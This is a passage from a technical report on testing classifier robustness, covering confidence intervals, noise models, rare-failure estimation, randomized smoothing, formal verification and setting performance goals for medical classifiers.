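NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the results for GPQA-Diamond. The accuracy estimates were similar, but the interval widths differed. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than the regression-free method. They were too wide because the simple formula counts differences between questions as uncertainty, even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, those differences should be counted, and the simple average is valid. Its intervals were still the widest, followed by those from the regression-free method and then the GLMM, which needs more assumptions about the data.

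Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each of these pairs, one model did better on the benchmark questions, but there was not enough evidence to conclude that it would do better on similar ones.

The GLMM also divides the variance into a part between questions, which corresponds to Var(*q*ᵢ), and a part within questions. A set of models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Their results on each question were more consistent for Penguins, but their accuracy differed more between Penguins questions. Extra trials would therefore help less, and extra questions more, in estimating how well the models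 would do on new Penguins questions.

### The training data

A frozen test evaluates one trained classifier without retraining it, so its interval leaves out how much the classifier would change if it were trained on different data. *Minimum standards for evaluating machine-learned models of high-dimensional data* calls this "model variation" and distinguishes it from technical variation, which appears when a laboratory measures the same sample again.

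Retraining on perturbed data covers only part of the model variation. Chuah and colleagues perturbed the training data 1,000 times, but always for the same 111 children. The other 48 children also had some influence on the classifiers, because the researchers used all the children to check their choice of metabolites. They divided the children at random 1,000 times, recorded which combination of metabolites had the highest test accuracy each time, and then favoured metabolites that came up often. This may have made the reported accuracies somewhat too high, and extra repetitions would not reveal such a bias.

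In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues report 95% intervals over runs that vary the data split, the training and the noise at the same time. They limit the noise to half the smallest distance between two points of different classes, so that a classifier could in principle avoid every error the noise causes. For a simple data set of 4,674 points, they used 1,200 runs.

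These intervals include more than the variation between noise draws, but their width still shrinks in proportion to 1 over the square root of the number of runs, even though the data set stays the same size. They measure how precisely the researchers know the average over possible splits of these 4,674 points. To imitate a new training set, a tester can draw a bootstrap sample of the training cases for each repetition and train the classifier on it, keeping the test cases separate.

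### The noise model

The tester also has to decide how errors in different features are related. Suppose a classifier adds up two measurements and labels a patient "disease" if the sum exceeds a threshold. A patient's sum is 1 unit above the threshold, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The correlation between the two errors then determines how often the label changes:

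| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the sum | Chance that the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 24% |
| +0.8 | 1.90 | 30% |

The amount of noise in each measurement is the same in all three rows. The errors mostly cancel in the sum when they are negatively correlated and reinforce each other when they are positively correlated.

Scher and Trügler (2022) tested this effect on real data sets in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*. They measured robustness as the probability that a prediction stays the same under noise, whether or not it was correct. They calculated this probability for each test case from 10,000 noise draws, first with independent errors and then with randomly chosen correlations between the errors, keeping the total variance equal.

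The two assumptions gave different robustness estimates for a random forest that classified iris flowers, but very similar estimates for a neural network that classified radar signals from the ionosphere. One possible reason is that the radar data have 32 features, which makes random correlations less likely to concentrate the noise in the direction that changes the label.

Scher and Trügler repeated the whole procedure 20 times, and the results of any two repeats had a correlation above 0.999, so the number of draws was large enough. Their estimates for the iris flowers still depended on an assumption about the noise, and a Monte Carlo interval would not have shown that dependence.

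Testers should measure the noise where possible. Scher and Trügler did this for a classifier that predicts poor visibility at Graz airport in Austria from ten weather variables. The weather data include ten alternative estimates for each hour, which show how uncertain each variable is and how the errors are related. When this noise was added to the inputs, every prediction had at least an even chance of staying the same, and many almost never changed.

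Laboratory medicine has published figures for measurement error. Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is Varied*, used them to test classifiers that diagnose COVID-19 from routine blood tests. The data came from 1,422 patients at a hospital emergency department in Milan. The researchers combined two kinds of variation, both as a percentage of the measured value. Analytical variation (CVA) is the difference between repeated measurements of a sample, and biological variation (CVI) is the natural change in one person over time. The standard deviation of the noise was

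measured value × √(CVA² + CVI²)

For patients without COVID-19, they took both figures from earlier studies. For infected patients, they estimated the biological variation from repeated blood tests.

The researchers tested seven standard types of classifier in 100 rounds of three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the patients and testing on the remaining third, in rotation. The best accuracy was 80% on the original data but only 50% on the perturbed data. Training a gradient boosting classifier (which combines many small decision trees) on 100 noisy copies of each patient's data raised the best accuracy on perturbed data to 79%. This is a favourable test of the remedy, though, because the training and test noise came from the same model.

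The fall to 50% is surprisingly large, given that the noise hardly changed the overall distribution of the four important features that the researchers checked. The assumption of independent errors may explain part of the fall. For example, neutrophils are a type of white blood cell, so a patient's neutrophil count and total white cell count tend to rise and fall together. Independent noise breaks this link and can create combinations that real patients seldom have. Campagner and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption and recommend studying noise models without it.

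They also counted a classifier as robust if the 95% intervals for its original and perturbed performance overlapped. This criterion depends on the number of repetitions, because with enough of them even a tiny loss of accuracy would separate the intervals.

The pancreatic cancer study also used measured variation, but it limited the size of the simulated errors. It changed 68% of the values by up to one coefficient of variation and the rest by between one and two. If real errors follow a normal distribution, about 5% of them are larger than two coefficients of variation. The liver cancer study instead assumed errors of up to 5%, 10% or 20% for every biomarker.

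*CODI* describes a way to preserve the relationships between errors. A laboratory measures the same quality-control sample repeatedly under different conditions and subtracts the average measurement from each one. For infrared spectra of biological samples, each difference is a whole spectrum, so it shows how errors at different wavelengths vary together.

A simulation can also create new patients. *Limits and Prospects of Molecular Fingerprinting for Phenotyping Biological Systems* matches the measurement noise and the differences between people to experimental data, then varies them to see how well a classifier would detect lung cancer. It simulates ten groups of people at each setting. If the simulated people are realistic, the differences between groups include the effect of which people happen to be in the study.

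If a tester can't measure the noise, it is still useful to repeat the test with several plausible noise models and report each result separately. Pooling the results into one interval would require knowing how likely each noise model is to be right.

### Simulated noise and real change

Simulating measurement error, even accurately, doesn't cover everything that can change after a classifier goes into use. For example, a hospital may start to treat different patients or buy a new instrument. Researchers call such changes natural distribution shifts. Most of the evidence on whether noise tests predict their effects comes from image classifiers.

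In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 classifiers of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, in 213 test conditions. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the original test set with new photographs. For classifiers without special robustness training, accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the new one, so a classifier could do well on new photographs just because it was good at the task.

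To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy expected from the clean accuracy

If classifiers with 80% clean accuracy typically get 70% on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, one of them that gets 72% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Effective robustness to simulated corruptions, such as noise and blur, had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it explains about 6% of the variation.

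Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors, but training classifiers on brightness changes did not make them substantially more robust to new data sets. Taori and colleagues concluded that researchers should also test robust classifiers on natural shifts.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They took models that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian, and compared their scores on artificially altered images with their scores on photographs taken at night or in real fog, rain and snow.

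| Simulated change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so calling a simulation "fog" is not evidence that it resembles real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues consider the average across simulations a reliable substitute for real conditions. But they did not adjust the scores for how well each model performed on clear images, and a good model will tend to score well on both simulated and real tests. This could account for much of the difference between their correlation of 0.76 and the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. Because the correlations concern the ranking of models, even a perfect correlation would not show that a simulated loss of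 five points means a real loss of five points.

Newer results also suggest that a ranking of classifiers may not hold under other perturbations. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares image classifiers trained in different ways, and their order under natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificially corrupted photographs. A fine-tuned classifier scored 75.5% there, one trained from scratch scored 72.2%, and three that learned partly by copying another network (distillation) scored between 70.7% and 71.2%. The researchers leave the disagreement unresolved because they had only one fine-tuned classifier and one trained from scratch. *CNS-Bench* (2025) finds that rankings can also change with the severity of a single corruption, such as contrast. Averaging over all severity levels would hide these changes.

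*CNS-Bench* also reports that a classifier trained further on an equal mixture of real and synthetic images became more accurate on a real data set with shifted conditions, with no significant loss on the original ImageNet. This is evidence that the synthetic images were useful for training, but not that accuracy on them predicts accuracy on real images.

The hospital could get more direct evidence by asking a second laboratory to measure stored samples from the same 50 patients. If accuracy fell much further than it did in the simulation, the noise model would be missing something important. The hospital would need results from several laboratories to estimate how much accuracy typically varies between them, and the number of laboratories would limit the precision just as the number of patients does.

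## What can random perturbations certify about rare or worst-case failures?

Random perturbations can show that errors under noise are rare, but they can't rule out a small change to the data that would cause one. Randomized smoothing turns repeated noise into a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. The guarantee applies to a new classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the original.

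### Average, probabilistic and worst-case robustness

Researchers use the word "robust" for at least three different claims:

| Claim | Meaning for the hospital | What random draws can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness | Accuracy under noise is high across patients | An estimate with a confidence interval |
| Probabilistic robustness | For this patient, noise rarely leads to a wrong label | An upper limit on the failure rate, at a chosen confidence level |
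| Worst-case robustness | For this patient, no change below a certain size leads to a wrong label | Only that the claim is false, if a draw causes an error |

A high mean perturbed accuracy doesn't mean that failure is rare for every patient, because the errors may be concentrated in a few of them. The mean does limit how many patients can have high failure rates. If it is 99%, at most 10% of patients can have a failure rate of 10% or more, because otherwise the mean failure rate would exceed 1%.

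Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue for measuring average robustness, which they call "tower robustness". Testers can estimate it without bias from a finite sample. They can't check worst-case robustness by trying every input, because even a small image of a handwritten digit has more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. Testers usually search for a harmful change instead, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

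Worst-case robustness may also be more than an application needs. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that some nearby inputs are very unlikely to occur, so an error on one of them may be acceptable if nobody is attacking the system. They propose a probabilistic definition, in which similar inputs from the real world must produce similar outputs with probability at least 1 − *ε*.

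### No failures in 1,000 draws

Suppose the hospital adds fresh noise to one patient's sample 1,000 times, and the classifier gives the right label every time. The failure rate could still be above zero. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, gives an upper limit for it. If *k* of *N* draws fail, the limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate *u* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

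Σ<sub>*j*=0..*k*</sub> C(*N*, *j*) *u*<sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *u*)<sup>*N*−*j*</sup> = 0.05

Here C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* draws out of *N*. With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − *u*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05, so *u* is approximately 3/*N*. For 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.3% with no failures, 0.47% with one and 1.05% with five.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to test AI control systems under noise. The limit is valid for any number of draws, as long as the draws are independent and have the same failure probability. To meet this condition, *CORE-RL* restarts the simulator from a new random state for every trial.

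Repeated predictions on the same patients are not independent evidence about future patients. Suppose the hospital tests 50 patients 20 times each and sees no failures. If the classifier always fails on 2% of patients, there is still a 36% chance that the 50 tested include none of them. A limit of 0.3% for future patients, which treats all 1,000 predictions as independent, would be far too optimistic. The limit for a single patient is valid, but with only 20 draws it is 14%.

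With 1,000 draws for each of the 50 patients, the hospital would have 50 separate limits. For all 50 to hold at once with 95% confidence, the limit for a patient with no observed failures has to rise from 0.3% to 0.69%.

Mu and Lim also recommend an exact binomial test over the Agresti–Coull interval, an approximation that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the data. In their example, two of 30 draws fail, and they test whether the failure rate is at most 1%. They report that the approximation supports this claim and the exact test does not. But the approximation's lower limit is 1.5%, which is evidence that the rate is above 1%, so the two methods agree here.

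### Multi-level splitting

Plain sampling needs many draws when failures are very rare. Even if no draw fails, it takes 299 draws to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within about 10% would take around 100 million draws, because the tester would need to see about 100 failures.

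Multi-level splitting reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure by breaking one rare event into a series of more common ones. Physicists used it in 1951 to study particles passing through barriers. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

Their method needs a score for how close each noisy input is to an error. For a classifier, they take the highest score that the network gives to any wrong class and subtract the score for the right class. The result is negative when the label is right, and an error occurs when it reaches zero. The method then works as follows:

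1. Draw many noisy versions of the input, for example 10,000, and calculate the error score for each.
2. Keep the 10% that are closest to an error. The lowest score among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy these points at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The steps follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which keeps the points distributed like the original noise above that level.
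5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares of points that passed each level.

If five rounds each keep 10% of the points and 40% of the points in the sixth round are errors, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million.

The savings grow as failures become rarer. For a rate of one in ten billion, the method needs ten levels. With 10,000 points and 1,000 steps per point, it takes about 100 million network evaluations. If the points at each level were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need about a trillion draws for the same precision.

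Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 required properties. Splitting found a violation of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed eight. By the zero-failure rule, each of those eight probably had a violation rate below three in ten billion. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

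The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. Plain sampling took about an hour and gave similar results where failures were common enough for it to work.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training also made failures rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3, failures became more common again after about 20 passes through the training data. A test that only checked whether any harmful change existed would not have measured how common failures were.

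Multi-level splitting estimates the failure rate but provides no guarantee. It stops and returns zero when the estimated rate falls below a chosen minimum, even though an attacker could still find a failure in the remaining region. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter decided against using it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

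The method can also miss failures if the points gather in the wrong part of the input space. Engineers use a closely related method, subset simulation, to estimate how often structures and machines fail. According to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), too few samples at each level can make its estimates very inaccurate. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, found that existing methods can break down when there are several separate failure regions. Their method borrows techniques from evolutionary optimisation for finding several solutions at once. A tester who uses splitting should therefore repeat it from different random starts, although the runs could agree and still all miss the same region.

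### Training for rare failures

Most work on probabilistic robustness has been about measuring it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 ways of training a classifier, using 229 models and seven image data sets. It defines an input's probabilistic robustness as the probability that its label remains correct under random perturbation, which is the per-case success rate *q*ᵢ.

Some of the methods train on random noise. Others use adversarial training, which searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains on the result. In most cases, adversarial training improved both probabilistic and worst-case robustness more than training on random noise did. However, it lowered clean accuracy, which the random-noise methods kept higher, and increased the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

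Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and use it to design a training method. They write the bound in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, but it simplifies to

failure rate ≤ average loss under noise / smallest loss at any error

The loss here is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. When the network makes an error, p is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.0069 under noise would therefore mean a failure rate of at most 1%.

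The tester still has to estimate the average loss by sampling, which can miss rare draws with a very high loss. The training method gives less weight to the most extreme harmful changes than ordinary adversarial training does, and it consistently improved probabilistic robustness in the experiments. The bound alone does not guarantee this, because a lower bound can rise while the true value stays the same.

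### Random noise and chosen changes

Noise can be much larger than a harmful change and still almost never cause an error. Consider a linear classifier that chooses a class by comparing a fixed weighted sum of 10,000 features with a threshold. Suppose an input lies at distance 1 from the boundary between the classes, and the tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to each feature.

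The total length of the noise is about 0.2 × √10,000 = 20, or twenty times the distance to the boundary. But the label changes only if the component of the noise pointing straight at the boundary exceeds 1. That component has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it would have to exceed five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

Someone who knows the weights can flip the label with a change of length just over 1. If all the weights are equal, this means changing each feature by slightly more than 0.01, a twentieth of the typical noise. A tester who added random noise 1,000 times would almost certainly see no errors. The tester could correctly conclude that the failure rate under this noise is below 0.3%, but that would not rule out the small change that always works.

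*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of features. In the example, noise would need a length of about 100 for its component toward the boundary to have a standard deviation of 1.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, develop this into a more general theory. They start with an input at distance *ε* from a flat boundary and draw random changes uniformly from a ball of radius *δ* around it. With *n* features, the probability that a draw crosses the boundary is at most

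½ (1 − *ε*²/*δ*²)<sup>*n*/2</sup>

If the ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary, this limit is 24% for the hospital's five substances and less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for a small colour image with 3,072 values. Random noise is therefore much better at revealing nearby boundaries in data with only a few measurements than in an image.

The researchers then prove that a classifier can be accurate and resist random noise, yet still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes. Their basic model has two classes, spread over two balls of radius 1 that overlap almost completely. As the number of features grows, nearly all inputs fall on the correct side of a flat boundary between the centres, but close to it. In this model, an attacker can find the shortest harmful change from the gradient, which measures how the network's loss responds to each feature. The same change tends to work on other inputs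 of the same class. Similar results hold for some curved boundaries.

This result depends on a small safety margin. In a second model, the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows, and random noise then causes errors at a steady rate. Because the margin prevents these errors, testing a classifier with random noise does not reveal its weakness.

Sutton and colleagues checked the theory on real image classifiers. For every image where an attack succeeded, they applied 2,000 random changes drawn from a ball whose radius was 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the smallest successful attack. The first three rows below are medians over two-class networks, and the last two are for 1,000-class networks.

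| Test images | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Any of 2,000 random changes succeeds (2×) | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

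At twice the attack's length, 2,000 random changes almost never revealed the weakness. At ten times the length, they revealed it in over a third of the images from the first three data sets, far more often than the flat-boundary formula predicts. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives at most a 0.02% chance that any of the 2,000 changes succeeds, but at least one succeeded for 40.6% of the images. The boundaries near these images may be strongly curved, or the attacks may not have found the shortest harmful changes.

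Training the networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images didn't make them significantly less vulnerable to attack, even with large amounts of noise, and their accuracy fell a lot. The researchers recommend adversarial training instead.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues use random noise to build a new, "smoothed" classifier that has a worst-case guarantee. To label an input *x*, it adds Gaussian noise to *x* many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to *x* shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the share of copies that get each label by much.

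The guarantee depends on how large the majority is. In this calculation, *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, and *p* is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. (It is unrelated to the share of replaced values, also written *p*.) If *p* is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label for every change with a length below

radius = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

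The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1.

The proof uses the least favourable classifier that still gives the winning label with probability *p* at *x*, which is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the change in the input. Moving the input a distance *r* towards that boundary lowers the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), which stays above one half until *r* reaches the radius. Any other classifier with the same *p* keeps its majority for at least that distance, so the proof applies to networks of any size or design.

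Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to count how often the classifier returns that label. They take the Clopper–Pearson lower limit at 99.9% confidence as *p*. If *p* isn't above one half, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.

Suppose *σ* = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label. The lower limit on the probability is then about 98.9%, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.1. If an image's brightness values are scaled from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 could alter 100 of the original values by 25 each or 1,000 by 8 each.

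Certifying a large radius takes many noisy copies of the input. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8*σ*. A radius of 5*σ* would take about 24 million copies.

Sutton and colleagues argue that the number of samples needed to certify robustness with noise may grow exponentially with the number of features. This is a strong objection to searching for the original classifier's errors at random, but smoothing doesn't have to find a rare error. In the linear example with 10,000 features, the winning label gets about 84% of the votes under noise of *σ* = 1. If 8,413 of 10,000 noisy copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.95, close to the true distance of 1. The original classifier has to work well under such strong noise, which is difficult in practice, so Cohen and colleagues train it on noisy images.

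The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, so the hospital would have to use the majority vote in practice. The original classifier might give a different label for the same sample, and a tiny change might still fool it. Each certificate covers only one input. It guarantees that the label won't change within the radius, but the label may be wrong. It doesn't cover changes larger than the radius, which could include shifting an image by a few pixels.

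Random sampling also has up to a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so up to ten would be expected across 10,000 certified images.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 2.0, the best certified share was 19%, from a classifier with 57% clean accuracy. Stronger noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise.

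The sampling must exactly match the procedure assumed in the proof. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines published code that discarded low-confidence predictions before counting the votes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions are discarded and 390 of the remaining 400 have the winning label. The code would estimate *p* from 97.5% of the remaining predictions, but the proof requires the share of all 1,000, which is 39% and too low for a certificate.

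### The cost of smoothing

Smoothing runs the network many times for every input. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, because 100 noisy copies were enough. *RRISE* (2026) describes ways to certify inputs with less computation, such as using fewer samples for easy inputs or reusing results from similar classifiers.

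Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a check that needs little computation, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They use a sample of unlabelled inputs to set the check's strictness so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs (5% in their main example) pass even though an attacker has changed the label.

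They compared the methods on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14:

| Method | Images certified | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap check alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap check, then full certificate if it fails | 72.4% | 829 |

The check takes one run, and the other 50 are for the majority vote that chooses the label. This method needs fewer runs than full smoothing but gives a weaker guarantee. Full smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate for each input separately, while the one-run check limits it only on average over inputs. The 5% of errors could all fall on one group of patients, for example. The limit is also an average over possible calibration samples, so a particular sample may give a higher error rate.

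### Formal verification

Formal verification analyzes the network mathematically instead of sampling. Exact methods determine whether any harmful change exists within a given limit, while conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no answer. A method is "sound" if it never certifies an input that has a harmful change within the limit. ISO's draft standard states that statistical approaches "are not sound", but that they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples. Sampling can therefore disprove worst-case robustness with one counterexample, but it cannot prove it, however many draws succeed. Randomized smoothing is closer to verification because it covers every change within the radius, but its certificates still have a small probability of error. Verification avoids that error but is harder to apply to large networks and usually needs access to their internal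 structure. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network calculates). Faster conservative methods now exist for some designs. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite one from 2023 that needs a single run per image and reaches a certified accuracy of 35.0% on ImageNet, compared with 56.1% for smoothing on a different network.

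## How is a performance goal tested against the interval?

A performance goal is a minimum accuracy, written *g*, that a classifier must reach. The tester sets *g* before the test, then calculates the interval. The classifier passes if the whole interval lies above *g*. A pass applies only to the quantity the interval estimates, which for a Monte Carlo interval is the average accuracy over noise draws on the test cases used.

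### Pass, fail or undecided

There are three possible results:

- If the lower limit is above the goal, the classifier meets it.
- If the upper limit is below the goal, the classifier misses it.
- If the goal lies inside the interval, the result is undecided.

The hospital's five runs at each noise level give all three results, depending on the goal:

| Noise level | Mean | 95% interval | Goal of 80% | Goal of 85% |
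|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.2 | 91.6% | 89.5% to 93.7% | Met | Met |
| *s* = 0.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% to 89.9% | Met | Undecided |
| *s* = 1.0 | 74.8% | 69.7% to 79.9% | Missed | Missed |

If the tester passed any classifier whose estimated mean was above the goal, one with a long-run mean just below the goal would pass almost half the time, however many repetitions the tester ran. At *s* = 0.5, this simpler rule would pass the classifier for the goal of 85%, although its long-run mean could easily be 83%.

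The lower-limit rule reduces this error to 2.5%, because a 95% interval lies entirely above the true value only 2.5% of the time. But it leaves many good classifiers undecided. Even with many repetitions, a classifier whose long-run mean is two standard errors above the goal passes only about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its long-run mean has to be 2.8 standard errors above the goal.

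A hospital that sets a goal to protect patients shouldn't treat an undecided result as a pass, although the result isn't evidence that the classifier is bad. More repetitions can often settle whether the classifier meets the goal on the same test cases. With about 154 repetitions, the hospital's interval at *s* = 0.5 would shrink to ±0.5 points, and if the mean stayed at 86%, the classifier would meet the goal of 85%.

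The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also suggests the lower-limit rule for medical devices in its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Its example of an acceptance criterion compares a confidence limit with a goal set in advance. FDA calls conclusions based on the estimate alone "not generally acceptable" in the primary analysis. It also warns that intervals can be too narrow if the analysis ignores repeated measurements of the same patient.

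The draft mentions that random noise can change a classifier's output, but it sets no goal for accuracy under noise. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti describe repeated measurement of the same patient as a basic "stress test". They also recommend planning a study so that a bad device seldom passes and an effective one has a reasonable chance of passing, for example more than 80%.

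The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was one of FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

### Where goals come from

Chuah and colleagues (2022) use a goal of 80% accuracy. They write that clinical significance "often" assumes at least this level, but they don't derive it from the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. The goal is therefore a convention, and it may be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.

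FDA's *DxGoals* (2025) is a software tool that derives goals from clinical risk. The user enters how common the disease is and the levels of risk at which doctors would act. The method comes from Pennello, a statistician at FDA, and relies on a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds of disease after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a test result, positive or negative, is the share of ill people who get that result divided by the share of healthy people who get it.

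One of FDA's examples is a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. Suppose 0.5% of women without symptoms will develop cervical cancer or a serious precursor within five years. Doctors want to examine women immediately if their risk is at least 1%, and let them wait five years if it is at most 0.25%. The test therefore has to at least double the risk when positive and at least halve it when negative. In terms of odds, this means a positive likelihood ratio above 2.01 and a negative one below 0.499.

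The tool also allows separate goals for sensitivity and the false positive rate (the share of people without the disease who test positive). In the example data, 32 of the 35 women with the disease test positive, as do 597 of the 1,572 women without it. The likelihood ratio intervals below are new calculations from these counts.

| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
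| Positive likelihood ratio | Above 2.01 | 2.41 | 2.14 to 2.71 | Met |
| Negative likelihood ratio | Below 0.499 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.41 | Met |
| Sensitivity | Above 66.7% | 91.4% | 77.6% to 97.0% | Met |
| False positive rate | Below 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.6% to 40.4% | Missed |

Every value in the sensitivity interval meets the sensitivity goal, but no value in the false positive interval meets the false positive goal. The test still meets both likelihood ratio goals because its high sensitivity makes up for the extra false positives. The separate goals are stricter because they don't allow this trade-off.

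Overall accuracy is a poor basis for a goal when the disease is rare. The test labels 62.7% of these women correctly, so it would fail a goal of 80% accuracy, but a program that called every woman healthy would pass with 97.8% while finding no disease.

The goals also vary a lot between uses. In FDA's ovarian cancer example, a positive result leads towards surgery, and doctors accept ten operations for every cancer found. Only about 0.16% of the women have the disease, so the positive likelihood ratio has to exceed 69.77. To meet that goal, a test that correctly clears 99% of healthy women (a specificity of 99%) would need a sensitivity of about 70%.

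A hospital could apply the goals in *DxGoals* to perturbed data, although they are not designed for noise tests. Instrument noise doesn't change the risk at which a doctor should act, so the classifier should meet the same goals at every noise level the hospital expects in use.

### Limits on the loss of accuracy

Instead of setting an absolute goal, a test can limit how much accuracy the classifier may lose. The hospital's classifier has a clean accuracy of 92% and a mean accuracy of 86% at *s* = 0.5, so it loses 6 points. For the same 50 patients, the interval for this loss is 2.1 to 9.9 points. The classifier meets an absolute goal of 80%, but whether it meets a 5-point limit on loss is undecided because the interval includes 5.

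A classifier that is already inaccurate may lose very little accuracy when its data is perturbed, so a limit on the loss is most useful alongside an absolute goal. A loss above the limit is a warning that the classifier depends on clean data.

ISO's draft standard for neural networks uses limits of this kind. It describes three quantities that a developer can compare with a threshold:

- the drop in performance between normal and perturbed data
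- the share of test instances in which the system responds wrongly to a perturbation
- the probability that a perturbation makes the system violate a required property

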